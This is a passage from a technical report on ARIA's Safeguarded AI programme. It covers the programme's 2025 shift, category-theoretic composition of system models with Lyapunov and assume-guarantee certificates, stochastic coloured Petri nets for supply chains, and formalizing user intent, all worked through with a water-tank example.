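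Some of these projects connect parts of a proof that researchers usually handle separately. Komendantskaya and Atkey, for example, want one logic for requirements on a neural network and requirements on the physical system that contains it. In the tank example, the network requirement might be "the network commands off at 88 litres or more" and the system requirement "the tank rarely overflows". Rosas studies "leaky" abstractions, in which details that the simpler model leaves out still affect its predictions. Bonchi's distances would measure how far two systems can differ in behaviour, which is necessary to meet the requirement for approximation.

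Three of the four projects on chance and ignorance have closed. ARIA's list gives no reasons, and "closed" may mean only that a grant ended as planned. No project is only about version control, but Kammar's closed project included it and Staton's active one includes it too.

### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning side of the programme. According to ARIA's funding page, up to five teams could receive funding to prepare proposals over three and a half months. In November 2025, shortly before those proposals were due, ARIA cancelled the whole track.

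Dalrymple gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He therefore expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon without a dedicated team, and thought it more likely than not that he would select none of the applicants. The programme would instead develop more ambitious tools, for software and hardware as well as physical systems.

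Frontier models will therefore have to learn the new language without a team to train them on it. This may be realistic, since GPT-5 could already write difficult proofs for KeYmaera X, a specialist tool. But KeYmaera X has years of published examples, and a new language will start with almost none. Dalrymple hopes AI companies will train their models on the open-source tools, because a proof checker gives feedback that a model can't easily game.

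ARIA narrowed the theory work at about the same time. John Baez, a category theorist who was not part of the programme, described the change in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) on his blog, Azimuth. Originally, a team led by David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK was going to integrate all the other teams' formalisms, which Baez calls "a huge job". By November 2025, ARIA had cut off all but a few teams from the main project and let the teams it cut off work on whatever they wanted. The main project kept three parts: software for programming with concepts from category theory, Myers's double operadic theory of systems, which describes how to build systems from parts, and a set of example applications.

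Baez based his account on conversations with people involved and apologised for any errors. It also doesn't match the labels on ARIA's list. ARIA lists Jade Master's project as closed, but Baez names her as the person building one of the applications. Many projects that he says are outside the core are still marked active. The label probably describes the grant rather than a team's role in the shared language.

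ARIA had already planned in its 2024 call to move from exploration to "a single cohesive solution" in the second phase, with a smaller budget. Corfield's (2025) slides, *Category-theoretic systems theory*, already placed the double operadic theory at the centre of the programme that February. The larger change was that ARIA no longer expected one team to combine everyone's work.

Nora Ammann later took over as director and set out the new aim in her thesis of May 2026. She argues that hard-coding any one modelling language would "prematurely cap the scope" of what people can do with the tools. She wants a common substrate in which specialists can express, combine and refine their own languages. It should allow discrete and continuous states, all the usual kinds of change over time, and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

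The substrate should also handle systems with infinitely many dimensions, such as the temperature at every point along a pipe. Its one restriction is that the set of possible states must be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. A line qualifies because countably many closed intervals of finite length cover it, and each is compact. The set of all continuous temperature profiles doesn't qualify under the usual measure of distance, but a modeller can meet the condition by allowing only profiles with some limit on their steepness.

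Ammann is betting that category theory can supply this substrate, because syntax trees, Petri nets and electronic circuits are all diagrams of objects related by rules. The difference from 2024 is smaller than it first appears, because the call already used the word "language(s)" and Ammann still compares the goal to Codd's model and SQL. But she now expects AI agents, rather than people, to be the heaviest users.

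The £18 million from the cancelled machine-learning track now pays for tools, and is about five times the original first-year budget for theory. The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, where teams build software with machine-checked proofs. This may produce useful results sooner, but such proofs seldom involve water levels, pump failures or unknown demand, so success there would be little evidence that the substrate can handle the tank.

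### The missing reference definition

The 2024 call required the theory teams to produce one dissertation-length definition of the language or languages, with a single lead author. Baez reported that Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write about 300 pages by September 2026. In July, Dalrymple, who had left ARIA by then, still expected publication in September.

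The document doesn't appear to have been published by early December 2026. ARIA's funding page doesn't mention it, and the list of projects still describes it as an intended output. The writers may have released it somewhere less visible, or it may be late.

Ammann lists the language's planned contents: a formal semantics, operations for composing models, a data format that supports version control, and a library of results about when properties of the parts carry over to the whole. Some of the theory is already public. Libkind and Myers have written *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, and Capucci and Myers published a paper in April 2026 on certificates of stability for connected systems. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, develops the category theory used to organise families of dynamical systems by the ways they can interact.

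In July, Dalrymple said the work on world models was all theory so far, with nothing people could try, though some implementation had begun. He expected useful tools at the end of 2027, when the programme also ends. That would leave little or no time to test them on real systems before the funding stops.

### One substrate or many languages

The alternative to a shared substrate is to keep the existing languages and write translators between them. One argument against this is that direct translation among 20 languages takes up to 380 one-way translators, whereas 40 are enough if every language translates to and from a common one. This argument is weaker now that AI systems can write translators easily.

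A stronger argument is that translations can change what a proof means. Suppose a translator turns the tank's PRISM model into an ordinary probabilistic program and replaces the unknown demand with equally likely draws. The computed probability of overflow becomes thousands of times lower, and nothing in the new program shows that this result depends on an added assumption about demand. Ruling this out requires a proof that the translation preserves the model's meaning, which in turn requires a framework that defines the meanings of both the model and the program.

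Separate models can also pass too little information to one another. ULTIMATE lets one model supply a number to another, but a single failure probability can't describe a relay that sticks for several minutes. In a shared substrate, the tank's model could connect to a model of the relay's full behaviour.

Specialised languages, however, are fast because they limit what can be expressed. PRISM relies on models having finitely many states, and Dice on programs having no recursion or continuous variables. No algorithm can be as fast for everything that Ammann wants the substrate to express. Each hosted language will still need its own checker, and someone must prove that the checker's answers are correct in the substrate's terms. Engineers are also more likely to notice a missing valve in a diagram drawn in their own notation than in an unfamiliar one.

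The programme's examples use a more specific language. A public notebook on the site of the research lab Ink & Switch presents one kind of Petri net as "a common language for complex systems", and uses it to model a gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. This fits Ammann's plan, since the substrate is supposed to host such languages, but it suggests a good language for one broad class of systems may be enough for many applications.

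Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, could also serve as a common setting. It can already hold definitions of Markov chains, differential equations and credal sets, along with proofs that translations between them are correct. Dalrymple says that the programme's own proof database, Kolm, will accept proofs that Lean has checked. A new common setting is therefore worth building mainly if its results about composition let engineers combine proofs about parts written in different languages without proving everything again.

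The tank would be a reasonable test of the substrate. One team could describe the water with a hybrid program, another the relay with a Markov chain, and a third the demand with IMP's named unknowns. The substrate would then have to produce a checkable limit on the probability of overflow without anyone rewriting the three models. ULTIMATE can't do this, and its answers are only approximate when models depend on each other in a loop. But it already runs on a laptop. Linked models are the safer choice for a developer who needs an answer before 2028.

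## Building systems from parts in the double operadic theory of systems

The double operadic theory of systems describes how to connect models of parts into a model of a whole, and how to derive facts about the whole from facts about the parts. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, and covers many kinds of model. The theory is one of the three pieces of work that stayed in ARIA's main project.

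### Categories and wirings

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for chaining the arrows. If one arrow goes from A to B and another from B to C, the rule gives an arrow from A to C. Chaining three arrows gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is joined first. Every object also has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it is chained with unchanged.

For example, the objects could be kinds of data and the arrows functions between them. In the tank, the gauge turns a level into a reading and the controller turns a reading into a command, so together they turn a level into a command. In another category, the objects are models and the arrows are sound abstractions. If model B is a sound abstraction of model A, and model C is a sound abstraction of B, then a safety proof about C also holds for A.

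A modelling language gains a precise form of compositionality from this. The expressions that people may write form one category, and the mathematical objects that they stand for form another. A functor is a translation between categories that respects chaining:

meaning(f, then g) = meaning(f), then meaning(g)

If a language's designers define the meaning of each basic part and check this law, they have defined the meaning of everything people can build from those parts. IMP's Markov categories extend this idea with rules for probability.

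A single chain is too simple for most systems, because a wiring may connect a tank, a pump and a controller at once. The word "operadic" in the theory's name refers to operads. An operad is like a category in which one arrow can start from several objects. An arrow can represent a wiring that combines several parts into one whole, which can then be a part in a larger wiring.

### Why there are two kinds of arrow

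Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, don't define what a system is, because people working on different problems need different definitions. Instead, anyone who adds a new kind of model has to supply four ingredients:

| Ingredient | Meaning | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | What a system exposes to its surroundings | The level that the gauge shows and the command that the pump receives |
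| Wiring | A pattern that connects interfaces | The gauge feeds the controller, which feeds the pump |
| System | A model that fits an interface | The rule for how the water level changes |
| Map | A comparison of one system with another | A simpler model of the tank, or a single run of it |

The theory assumes that a system affects its surroundings only through its interface. If the tank leaks onto the relay that switches the pump, the wiring does not include this interaction, so nothing derived from the wiring accounts for it.

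Wirings and maps need separate rules because a wiring combines parts into a new system, while a map relates the states of two systems without changing either. A double category has both kinds of arrow, along with squares that record when a wiring and a map are compatible. If engineers have a map from a detailed model of a pump to a simpler one, and the map is compatible with the wiring, the theory gives a map from the whole system with the detailed pump to the whole system with the simpler pump. This lets them simplify a large model one part at a time.

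Earlier theories based on operads had wirings, but they either had no maps between systems or allowed them only between systems with the same interface. Other theories allowed maps between systems with different interfaces, but required every interface to split into inputs and outputs. Libkind and Myers's theory has wirings and allows maps between systems with different interfaces, without requiring that split.

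### Petri nets and counters

The first of the two main examples uses Petri nets. A Petri net has a set of species and a set of transitions, each of which consumes and produces certain species. One small net describes infection, which turns a susceptible person and an infected person into two infected people. Another describes recovery, which turns an infected person into a recovered one.

An open Petri net also has ports, each of which exposes a species. The infection net exposes "susceptible" and "infected", and the recovery net exposes "infected" and "recovered". A wiring joins the two "infected" ports, which merges those species into one. The result is the standard SIR model of an epidemic, in which people go from susceptible to infected to recovered.

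A map can then merge "susceptible" with "recovered", giving a simpler model in which people can catch the disease again. This model is a sound abstraction because it allows every run of the SIR model, as well as runs with reinfection.

The other example uses Moore machines. A Moore machine has a set of states, an update function that computes the next state from the current state and an input, and a readout function that computes an output from the state. A wiring for these machines has two functions. One computes the input of each part from the outside input and the parts' outputs, and the other computes the output of the whole.

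Libkind and Myers start with a counter that holds 0 or 1 and flips only when its input is 1. They connect two of these counters so that the first one's output is the second one's input. While the outside input is 1, the first counter flips at every step, and the second flips whenever the first was at 1. With the second counter's digit written first, the pair goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then starts again, so it counts to four.

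They call the result a counter modulo 4, but it works as one only while the input stays at 1. If the input changes to 0 when the first counter is at 1, the first counter stops and the second keeps flipping. In a correct counter, the second digit would flip only when the first counter and the outside input are both 1. The rule for combining machines followed the wiring correctly, so the error is in the wiring, and a compositional language does not prevent engineers from making such errors.

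Maps can also represent runs, which are sequences of states where every step follows the machine's update function. A run of a machine is a map to it from a clock, a machine whose state is a whole number that goes up by one at every tick. The map assigns one of the machine's states to each moment. Runs of separate parts combine into a run of the whole if they agree on what passes along the wires.

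### Two tanks in series

The same definitions cover differential equations if the update function gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state. Consider two tanks, one above the other, without the pump and controller of the earlier example. Each drains through a pipe at a rate, in litres per hour, equal to the number of litres it holds. Write x for the upper tank's level, y for the lower tank's, and a prime for a rate of change. If water enters the upper tank at a litres per hour and the lower tank at m litres per hour, the parts are:

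x′ = a − x, with outflow x

y′ = m − y, with outflow y

The wiring sends the upper tank's outflow into the lower tank, so m = x. Substituting this gives the whole, which has state (x, y), input a, output y and the equations

x′ = a − x and y′ = x − y.

The behaviour of the whole also follows from the parts. Suppose both tanks start empty and 40 litres an hour enter the upper one. Its equation alone gives

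x(t) = 40(1 − e⁻ᵗ).

Using this curve as the lower tank's inflow gives

y(t) = 40(1 − e⁻ᵗ − te⁻ᵗ).

After three hours the upper tank holds 38 litres and the lower one 32, and both levels approach 40.

This was easy because water flows only one way. If the lower tank also affected the upper one, we couldn't solve for the upper tank first. Libkind and Myers acknowledge that we can't always work out everything about a whole from its parts, though we can often derive some of its behaviour.

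### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system returns to a steady state after a disturbance. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the steady state, is positive everywhere else, and falls along every path towards the steady state. The total energy of a swinging pendulum slowed by friction falls in roughly this way. As with KeYmaera X's differential invariants, one can check a Lyapunov function from rates of change without solving the equations.

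A part of a larger system also has inputs, which may keep disturbing it. Its Lyapunov function therefore needs to decrease only when its value is large compared with the disturbance. Meeting this condition establishes input-to-state stability, a property that Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. Small disturbances then cause only small deviations, which die out when the disturbances stop.

For the upper tank, let x and a now stand for deviations from the normal level of 40 litres and the normal inflow of 40 litres an hour. The equation x′ = a − x still holds, and x² is a suitable function:

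rate of x² = 2x(a − x) = 2ax − 2x² ≤ a² − x²

The last step holds because 2ax is never more than a² + x². So x² falls whenever the level is further from normal than the inflow is.

### Matching guarantees with assumptions

In assume-guarantee reasoning, which Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985, one proves a guarantee about each part under an assumption about its surroundings, then checks that the other parts' guarantees make the assumption true. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) adds this method to the double operadic theory.

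They begin with plain safety, where each state is either safe or unsafe. A part passes if two statements hold:

- If the state is safe and the input satisfies the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output satisfies the guarantee.

A wiring passes if the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee of the whole system and, together with the assumption about the outside input, imply every part's assumption. If all the parts and the wiring pass, so does the whole system.

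In the original tank example without pump failures, "safe" could mean that the level is below 92 litres. The tank's assumption is that the command is "off" at readings of 88 litres or more and that people never put water back. The controller has no memory, so it can be part of the wiring. If engineers replace it with a neural network, they only need to check the new wiring by showing that the network commands "off" at every reading from 88 up to 92 litres.

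The proof can move forward one step at a time, because the present state determines the guarantee and the assumption affects only the next state. The argument is therefore not circular, even though the tank's safety depends on the controller's commands, which depend on the tank's level.

For Lyapunov functions, Capucci and Myers replace these yes-or-no statements with quantities. In a slightly simplified form, a part with Lyapunov function V has an assumption α, which measures the size of its input, and a guarantee γ, which measures the size of its output. They must satisfy

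rate of V ≤ α(input) − V

γ(output) ≤ V

For several parts, one adds up the functions V, α and γ. The wiring then has to satisfy

α(inputs of the parts) ≤ α(outside input) + κ(γ(outputs of the parts))

The function κ, which they call the slack, limits how much the parts may disturb one another. Let W be the sum of the parts' Lyapunov functions. Combining the three inequalities gives

rate of W ≤ α(outside input) − W + κ(W)

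So κ(W) must be smaller than W, by a margin that grows with W. Otherwise the parts could disturb one another as fast as they settle.

### The condition applied to the two tanks

Let y also stand for a deviation from 40 litres. Simply adding x² and y² fails the test. The lower tank's assumption is x², which is as large as the upper tank's guarantee, so κ(W) would have to be at least W. The tanks are stable anyway, and giving the upper tank twice the weight is enough to prove it:

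| | Upper tank | Lower tank |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | 2x² | y² |
| Assumption | 2a² | x² |
| Guarantee | 2x² | y² |

The wiring condition is now 2a² + x² ≤ 2a² + κ(2x² + y²), which holds if κ halves its input. With W = 2x² + y², this gives

rate of W ≤ 2a² − W/2

Suppose the inflow always stays within 5 litres an hour of normal. Then 2a² is at most 50, and W can't rise above 100 if both tanks start at their normal levels. The lower tank therefore stays within 10 litres of normal, and if it holds 50 litres it never overflows. The true limit is 5 litres, so the bound from combining the two certificates is valid but twice as large as necessary.

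Now add a controller that treats the lower tank's outflow as a measure of demand. For each litre an hour above normal, it adds g extra litres an hour to the upper tank, so a = gy. If g is 0.5, the condition becomes

0.5y² + x² ≤ κ(2x² + y²)

Halving still works, so the loop is stable.

Connecting stable parts can produce an unstable whole. If g is 4, each tank still has a valid Lyapunov function of its own, but the two together are unstable. Suppose the upper tank starts 20 litres above normal and the lower one 10. Then x′ = 4 · 10 − 20 = 20 and y′ = 20 − 10 = 10, so each deviation grows at a rate equal to its own size. After an hour they are about 54 and 27 litres.

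The wiring condition detects the problem. If the upper tank has weight c instead of 2, κ must multiply its input by at least 1/c to cover the lower tank's assumption and by at least 16c to cover the upper tank's. Their product is always 16, so at least one of them is 4 or more. But the factor must be below 1, so no choice of weights works.

### Open choices and chance

A map from an ordinary clock describes a run only if each state and input determine the next state. A random system needs more than the probabilities of its states given separately for each minute. The sticking relay, for example, could have the same probability of failure in every minute as a relay with independent faults. To tell them apart, a model needs the joint probabilities of whole sequences of states.

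Wang's *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) extends the theory so that a run consists of joint distributions over longer and longer sequences. Each update is still an ordinary function, and anything uncertain enters as an extra, named input. For example, the tank's next level would depend on the present level, the command, the draw and whether the pump fails. The states of a second machine can serve as names for Knightian choices, much as in IMP.

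Wang combines the runs of connected parts by assuming that the parts are independent given what passed between them. If damp can damage both the gauge and the relay, this assumption is false unless the model includes the damp. The probabilities the construction gives for the first eleven minutes of a combined run may also be inconsistent with those it gives for the first ten. Wang notes that simple examples of this exist and leaves the conditions that would prevent it to future work.

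In *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories*, Lynch, Myers and colleagues (2026) instead changed the clock so that it supplies new randomness at every tick, like a growing list of random numbers. They proved that maps from this clock to a random machine correspond exactly to the machine's random runs. A similar clock with a growing list of open choices gives runs for nondeterministic machines.

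A model of the tank must represent both chance and ignorance, and neither clock combines them. Lynch and colleagues explain that the usual construction for convex sets of distributions lacks a property their method requires, so they plan to use Liell-Cock and Staton's named choices instead. They are also working on random change in continuous time, but the foundations for it are "not yet in place".

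The certificates have a similar limitation. Capucci and Myers's rules can prove that a system stays safe or returns to normal, but not that the probability of harm is below a limit. Capucci and Myers plan to add supermartingale certificates, which were used earlier to prove the tank's limit of 3.3 in 100,000. At present, the rules can't derive the tank's specification from separate proofs about its parts.

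### Whether category theory is worth the trouble

Engineers already combine stability proofs without category theory. *Stability and stabilization* explains how to add suitably matched Lyapunov functions for two systems in series and gives a condition for feedback loops. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* extends such conditions to any number of connected systems, and *The Small-Gain Condition for Infinite Networks Modeled on ℓ∞-Spaces* (2025) studies networks of infinitely many systems.

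The engineers' methods can also be simpler. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) describes how to check a large linear system one loop at a time. A part's gain is the most it can amplify a signal, and a loop passes if the product of its two gains is below 1. In the loop above, the upper tank with its controller has gain g and the lower tank has gain 1, so the loop passes if g is below 1. This is the same answer with much less work. Capucci and Myers work through only one connection, two systems in series, which they take from Sontag.

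One advantage of the theory is that its categorical rules have the same form for the safety of discrete machines and the stability of differential equations, while those theorems cover only one kind of property. The rules also allow a certificate for a simplified model to carry over to the detailed one through a map. This would be useful for systems that combine software with pipes and pumps. However, the unification is incomplete. Capucci and Myers's general construction doesn't accommodate slack, so they built a separate one for Lyapunov functions. They also give no example that connects a discrete controller to a differential equation, as the tank example requires.

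The abstraction causes difficulty even for specialists. The main object in Libkind and Myers's paper is a "symmetric monoidal loose right module". It is "loose" because combining parts in different orders gives results that are equivalent but not identical. Myers's earlier account of the theory treated some of these results as identical. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, which he co-wrote, acknowledges the mistake and develops a repair over about 80 pages. Smaller errors also occur, as in Capucci and Myers's series example, where the printed condition compares the first part's guarantee with that part's own assumption instead of the second part's.

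Supporters can reply that only the people who build the tools need this mathematics. An engineer would draw a wiring diagram, and software would check the conditions. The software could also catch errors like the wrong subscript, because the two sides of the printed condition measure different things.

That software is still mostly a plan. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work. Nachmany's slides for a Topos Institute seminar, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, list two remaining tasks: making example certificates for specific Moore machines and fully explaining how to use them. For a single control loop, an engineer has little reason to switch yet. The theory would be more useful for a system whose parts need different kinds of model, but nobody has yet published a certified example of such a system.

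## Stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets for physical operations

A stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net (SDCPN) describes an operation in which machines and people share resources, physical quantities change continuously, and some events happen at random. It combines chance, differential equations and connected parts in one language, but it cannot leave a choice unspecified. ARIA's programme uses SDCPNs for its industrial examples. A September 2026 post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook builds an SDCPN from an ordinary Petri net, using the gas supply chain as the main example.

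### A gas supply chain, one feature at a time

A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which change the net's state. When a transition fires, it removes tokens from its input places and adds tokens to its output places. The species in the previous section's epidemic model are places.

In the example, a supplier delivers liquid nitrogen by road tanker and decides when to refill each customer's tank. The plain net has one token for each unit of nitrogen. The tank starts with 42 units and has room for 54. One transition lets the customer draw a unit, and another lets a unit boil off. The supplier places an order when 15 units are left, and a tanker then delivers 12.

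A plain net shows only which events can happen and in what order, but this is enough to find some design errors. In one variant, the supplier ignores what boils off and places an order after every 8 units the customer draws. If enough nitrogen boils off, the tank empties before the eighth draw. The customer can't draw any more, so the supplier never places an order, and the net is stuck forever.

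The next feature is random timing. Every transition that could fire gets a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay fires. With exponential delays, a transition with rate λ fires within a short time dt with probability of about λ dt. When the tank is half full and a tanker is on its way, the rates per hour are 0.80 for a draw, 0.16 for boil-off and 1/6 for the tanker's arrival. A draw therefore comes first with probability

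0.80 / (0.80 + 0.16 + 0.17) ≈ 71%.

With timing, the net can show how sharing a tanker between two customers can cause one of them to run out. Suppose the first customer's tank falls to its reorder level of 16 units just after the tanker has left for the second customer. On average, the tanker needs 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the first customer, a total of 19 hours. The first customer's tank loses 0.96 units an hour, so 16 units last only about 17 hours.

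Exponential delays are a poor model of journeys, though. If the delay were exponential with a mean of six hours, about 3% of journeys would end within ten minutes and about 6% would take more than 17 hours.

Colours are data that tokens carry. In the next version, each tanker's token records which gas it holds, and a guard on this colour prevents an oxygen tanker from being assigned to a nitrogen order. With three tankers and three customers, the mix of tankers can matter more than their number. According to the post, converting one nitrogen tanker to oxygen can end the oxygen shortages.

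Colours can also change while a token stays in its place, following a differential equation. A single token now represents a whole tank, with its level and pressure as real numbers. Gas that boils off raises the pressure until a relief valve opens and lets some out. This also fixes the journey times. When a tanker leaves, the net draws a realistic duration, writes it on the tanker's token and counts it down to zero. The resulting model has these elements:

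| Element | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Customers' tanks, tankers, waiting orders |
| Colours of a tank | Level, pressure |
| Colours of a tanker | Type of gas, hours left in the journey, whether the supplier has hired it temporarily |
| Transitions | Order, dispatch, arrival, opening of the relief valve, failure and restart of the supplier's plant |

The last feature adds noise to the differential equation:

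dx = f(x, p) dt + σ(x, p) dB

Here x is the colour, p stands for constants such as flow rates, f is the trend, B is a continuous random path called Brownian motion, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The gas model doesn't use this feature because its customers draw gas at a constant rate.

The post's model of a truck fleet does use it, for road conditions that vary during a trip. Each of the eight trucks has 19 data fields, including the wear on its brakes, engine and tyres. The most worn of these three determines how likely the truck is to break down, so the rate of a random transition depends on colours that also change. The third model is of a semiconductor factory, where batches of wafers go through 28 steps and return repeatedly to the same machines. This model adds delayed discovery of faults, because every step can introduce defects but the factory counts them only at the final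 inspection.

### The tank as a net

The tank needs only one token. Its colour consists of the level x in litres and the time t in minutes since the last reading, and its place shows what the pump is doing:

| Place | How the colour changes |
|---|---|
| Pump off | x′ = −d, t′ = 1 |
| Pump on | x′ = 4 − d, t′ = 1 |
| Overflowed | Nothing changes |

Two kinds of transition move the token:

- **Read** fires when t reaches 1 and resets it to 0. If x is below 88, the token goes to "Pump on". Otherwise it goes to "Pump off" with probability 0.999 and to "Pump on", as a pump failure, with probability 0.001. Each of the two pump places needs its own copy of this transition.
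- **Overflow** takes the token from "Pump on" to "Overflowed" when x reaches 100.

The token starts with x = 90 and t = 0. Its starting place is also random, with the same two probabilities, because the controller has just taken its first reading.

Unlike the PRISM model, the net tracks the volume of water between readings and doesn't round it to whole litres. But d, the amount of water people draw per minute, has to be a known number or a random quantity. Even when two transitions compete at the same moment, an SDCPN picks one at random with fixed probabilities, whereas a plain Petri net doesn't specify which one fires. If d is zero, the net gives the same overflow probability as before, 3.3 in 100,000, but showing that zero is the worst demand takes a separate argument outside the net.

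To make the demand noisy, a modeller would have to invent a distribution for it, as in an ordinary probabilistic program. Brownian motion is also unbounded, so without extra guards the demand would sometimes become negative and add water to the tank.

The net handles the sticking relay much better. The relay gets its own token, which moves between the places "Working" and "Stuck" after random delays. An enabling arc, which checks for a token without removing it, keeps the pump running while the relay is stuck, so the rest of the net doesn't have to be redesigned.

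### Air traffic

Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed SDCPNs in the early 2000s at the National Aerospace Laboratory in the Netherlands to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure in tests. Their main application was free flight, a proposal to make pilots rather than air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. One controller can handle only 10 to 20 aircraft, so the change might have allowed more traffic.

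A model of free flight has to include pilots, instruments, procedures and weather. Everdij, Klompstra and colleagues (2004), in *Compositional specification of a multi-agent system by Dynamically Coloured Petri Nets*, used an earlier, noise-free version of these nets. They built a small local net for each part, then connected the local nets in ways that never change the number of tokens in any of them. But adding a connection often meant duplicating transitions inside a local net, and the number of connections grew roughly with the square of the model's size. They solved both problems by drawing a box around each local net and letting an arc begin or end at the edge of the box, so that one arc could replace many.

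Simulations based on such a model indicated that the first free-flight designs could not safely handle more traffic than conventional control. *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata, Stochastic Differential Equations and Petri Nets* (Everdij and Blom, 2010) reports that this finding led designers to develop a more advanced version. This is good evidence that these nets can inform real safety decisions, but the simulations only estimated the collision risk and did not prove a bound on it.

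### General stochastic hybrid systems

A general stochastic hybrid system has a set of modes, each with its own differential equation, which may include noise. It can jump between modes at random, at a rate that depends on its state. It must also jump when its state reaches a boundary, as the tank does when t reaches 1.

Everdij and Blom proved that, under certain conditions, one can translate any SDCPN into such a system and back without changing the probabilities of its behaviour. Engineers can therefore build a model as a net, where parts are easy to connect, and analyse it with methods for hybrid systems.

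But the translation can make a model much larger. In Everdij and Blom's example, an aircraft's engine and navigation system each fail and recover at random. The net has seven places and becomes a hybrid system with eight modes, one for each combination of working or failed engine, working or failed navigation, and flying or landed. Every further part that can fail independently would double the number of modes, so the translation runs into the same state explosion that limits PRISM.

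### What can be proved about such a net

If a net has finitely many states, a computer can check them all and prove that some never occur. In the plain gas net, for example, the tank never becomes full enough to vent gas. Adding random delays doesn't change this, because the plain net already allows its events in every possible order and is therefore a sound abstraction of the timed net. The proof doesn't apply to the final gas model, where pressure also causes venting.

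Listing states no longer works when colours are real numbers. The ARIA SgAI Notebook calls formal guarantees for such nets an open research problem and offers simulation for now. Sampling methods that concentrate on rare events, like those in the free-flight studies, make simulation faster but still produce only estimates. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) cites tools for hybrid Petri nets, a related class. One of these tools, HYPEG, also relies on simulation.

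One way to obtain a proof is to build a sound abstraction with finitely many states. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) covers this method along with certificates, and lists the large dimension of some systems as a difficulty. This difficulty is serious for the truck fleet. If each of a truck's 19 fields had only ten values, one truck would have 10¹⁹ states, and eight trucks would have 10¹⁵².

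Supermartingale certificates are another route. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (October 2026) reports that earlier safety certificates for stochastic hybrid systems covered jumps that happen at random or when the controller chooses, but not jumps forced by reaching a boundary. The paper addresses forced jumps caused by physical contact. Many of the important events in the gas model are also forced, such as a tanker arriving when its countdown reaches zero or a valve opening at a set pressure.

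The tank is easy to prove things about, despite its forced jumps. Once d is fixed, nothing random happens between readings, so the certificate from the section on probability bounds still works with one check per reading. The gas model has no such regular schedule, and its events depend on several tanks and tankers at once. All three industrial models use written rules to make decisions. Replacing those rules with a neural network, as the programme intends, would make a proof even harder.

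### Why supply chains became a testbed

HASH, a software startup, leads the programme's work on supply chains. Its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, explains the choice of supply chains in another post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook. They are too complicated for people to predict informally, but they consist of things that modellers can list, such as factories, routes, stock and orders. Many of their safety requirements are concrete. Their worst failures often come from rare combinations of events, such as a port closure during a surge in demand, which past records may not contain.

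His example is a delayed vaccine shipment slowly getting too warm. An AI controller could let it continue, put it in cold storage, reroute it or send replacement stock. The objective is to reduce waste, delay and cost. The specification is a separate list of things the controller must not do, such as delivering a batch that has failed its quality assessment or taking stock from a higher-priority destination for a lower-priority one.

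A simple check on the controller's commands can enforce the priority rule if the priorities are known. The requirement that no intervention may increase the risk of the vaccine getting too warm is harder to enforce because it compares each action with a default, which raises the same difficulties as the doubled tank model.

### Validation with practitioners

In 2025, HASH conducted more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, which HASH wrote, describes how HASH used the interviews to build a library of processes and worked with the University of Oxford and others to turn those processes into mathematical models.

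The interviews are good evidence about what the models should contain, but they don't show that the models predict correctly. HASH generated synthetic data to develop prototypes, and acknowledges that proper validation needs companies' own records. Those are hard to get, and many important decisions depend on experience that nobody has written down. HASH planned to test the most promising applications with multinational firms in 2026. In May of that year, Vilkinsons wrote that HASH was working with chemical and biopharmaceutical companies and looking for partners in other industries.

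The notebook's September post doesn't compare its three models with real operations. It lists their simplifications, but its defence of one is weak. In the factory model, workers can't split a batch and redo only part of it. The post argues that comparisons between policies remain valid because every policy faces the same restriction. But as the post notes, splitting batches would make contamination less damaging, so leaving out this option could make early maintenance look better than it is.

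The truck model also seems to contain a factual error that a fleet manager would probably notice. The post describes the EU limit as 9 hours of continuous driving, and the model follows this with 11 hours of rest. Nine hours is the normal daily limit, and drivers must also take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. Without that break, the model would predict that some deliveries arrive earlier than they could, and a proof about the model would include the same mistake.

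## Modelling tools shared by AI agents and human auditors

No proof checker can catch the driving-hours mistake in the truck model. As AI systems take over writing models and finding proofs, people's main remaining job is to make sure the model and the specification describe what they care about. ARIA's programme is funding tools for this job, including CatColab and alifib. These tools will have to compete with established languages such as Lean, which AI systems already write well.

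### From intent to a formal statement

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". In its example, a user asks for code that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one 2 or removing both, and a language model has to guess. A formal statement such as "the result contains exactly the numbers that occur once in the original list" specifies that both should be removed.

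Such statements range from partial to complete. A test covers one case, and an assertion checks a condition whenever the program runs. A logical contract covers every possible input, but someone must prove that the program satisfies it. The most complete statements are written in specialised languages and are detailed enough to generate the program. Lahiri reports that one such system has turned prose descriptions of 20 network data formats into provably correct code for reading them.

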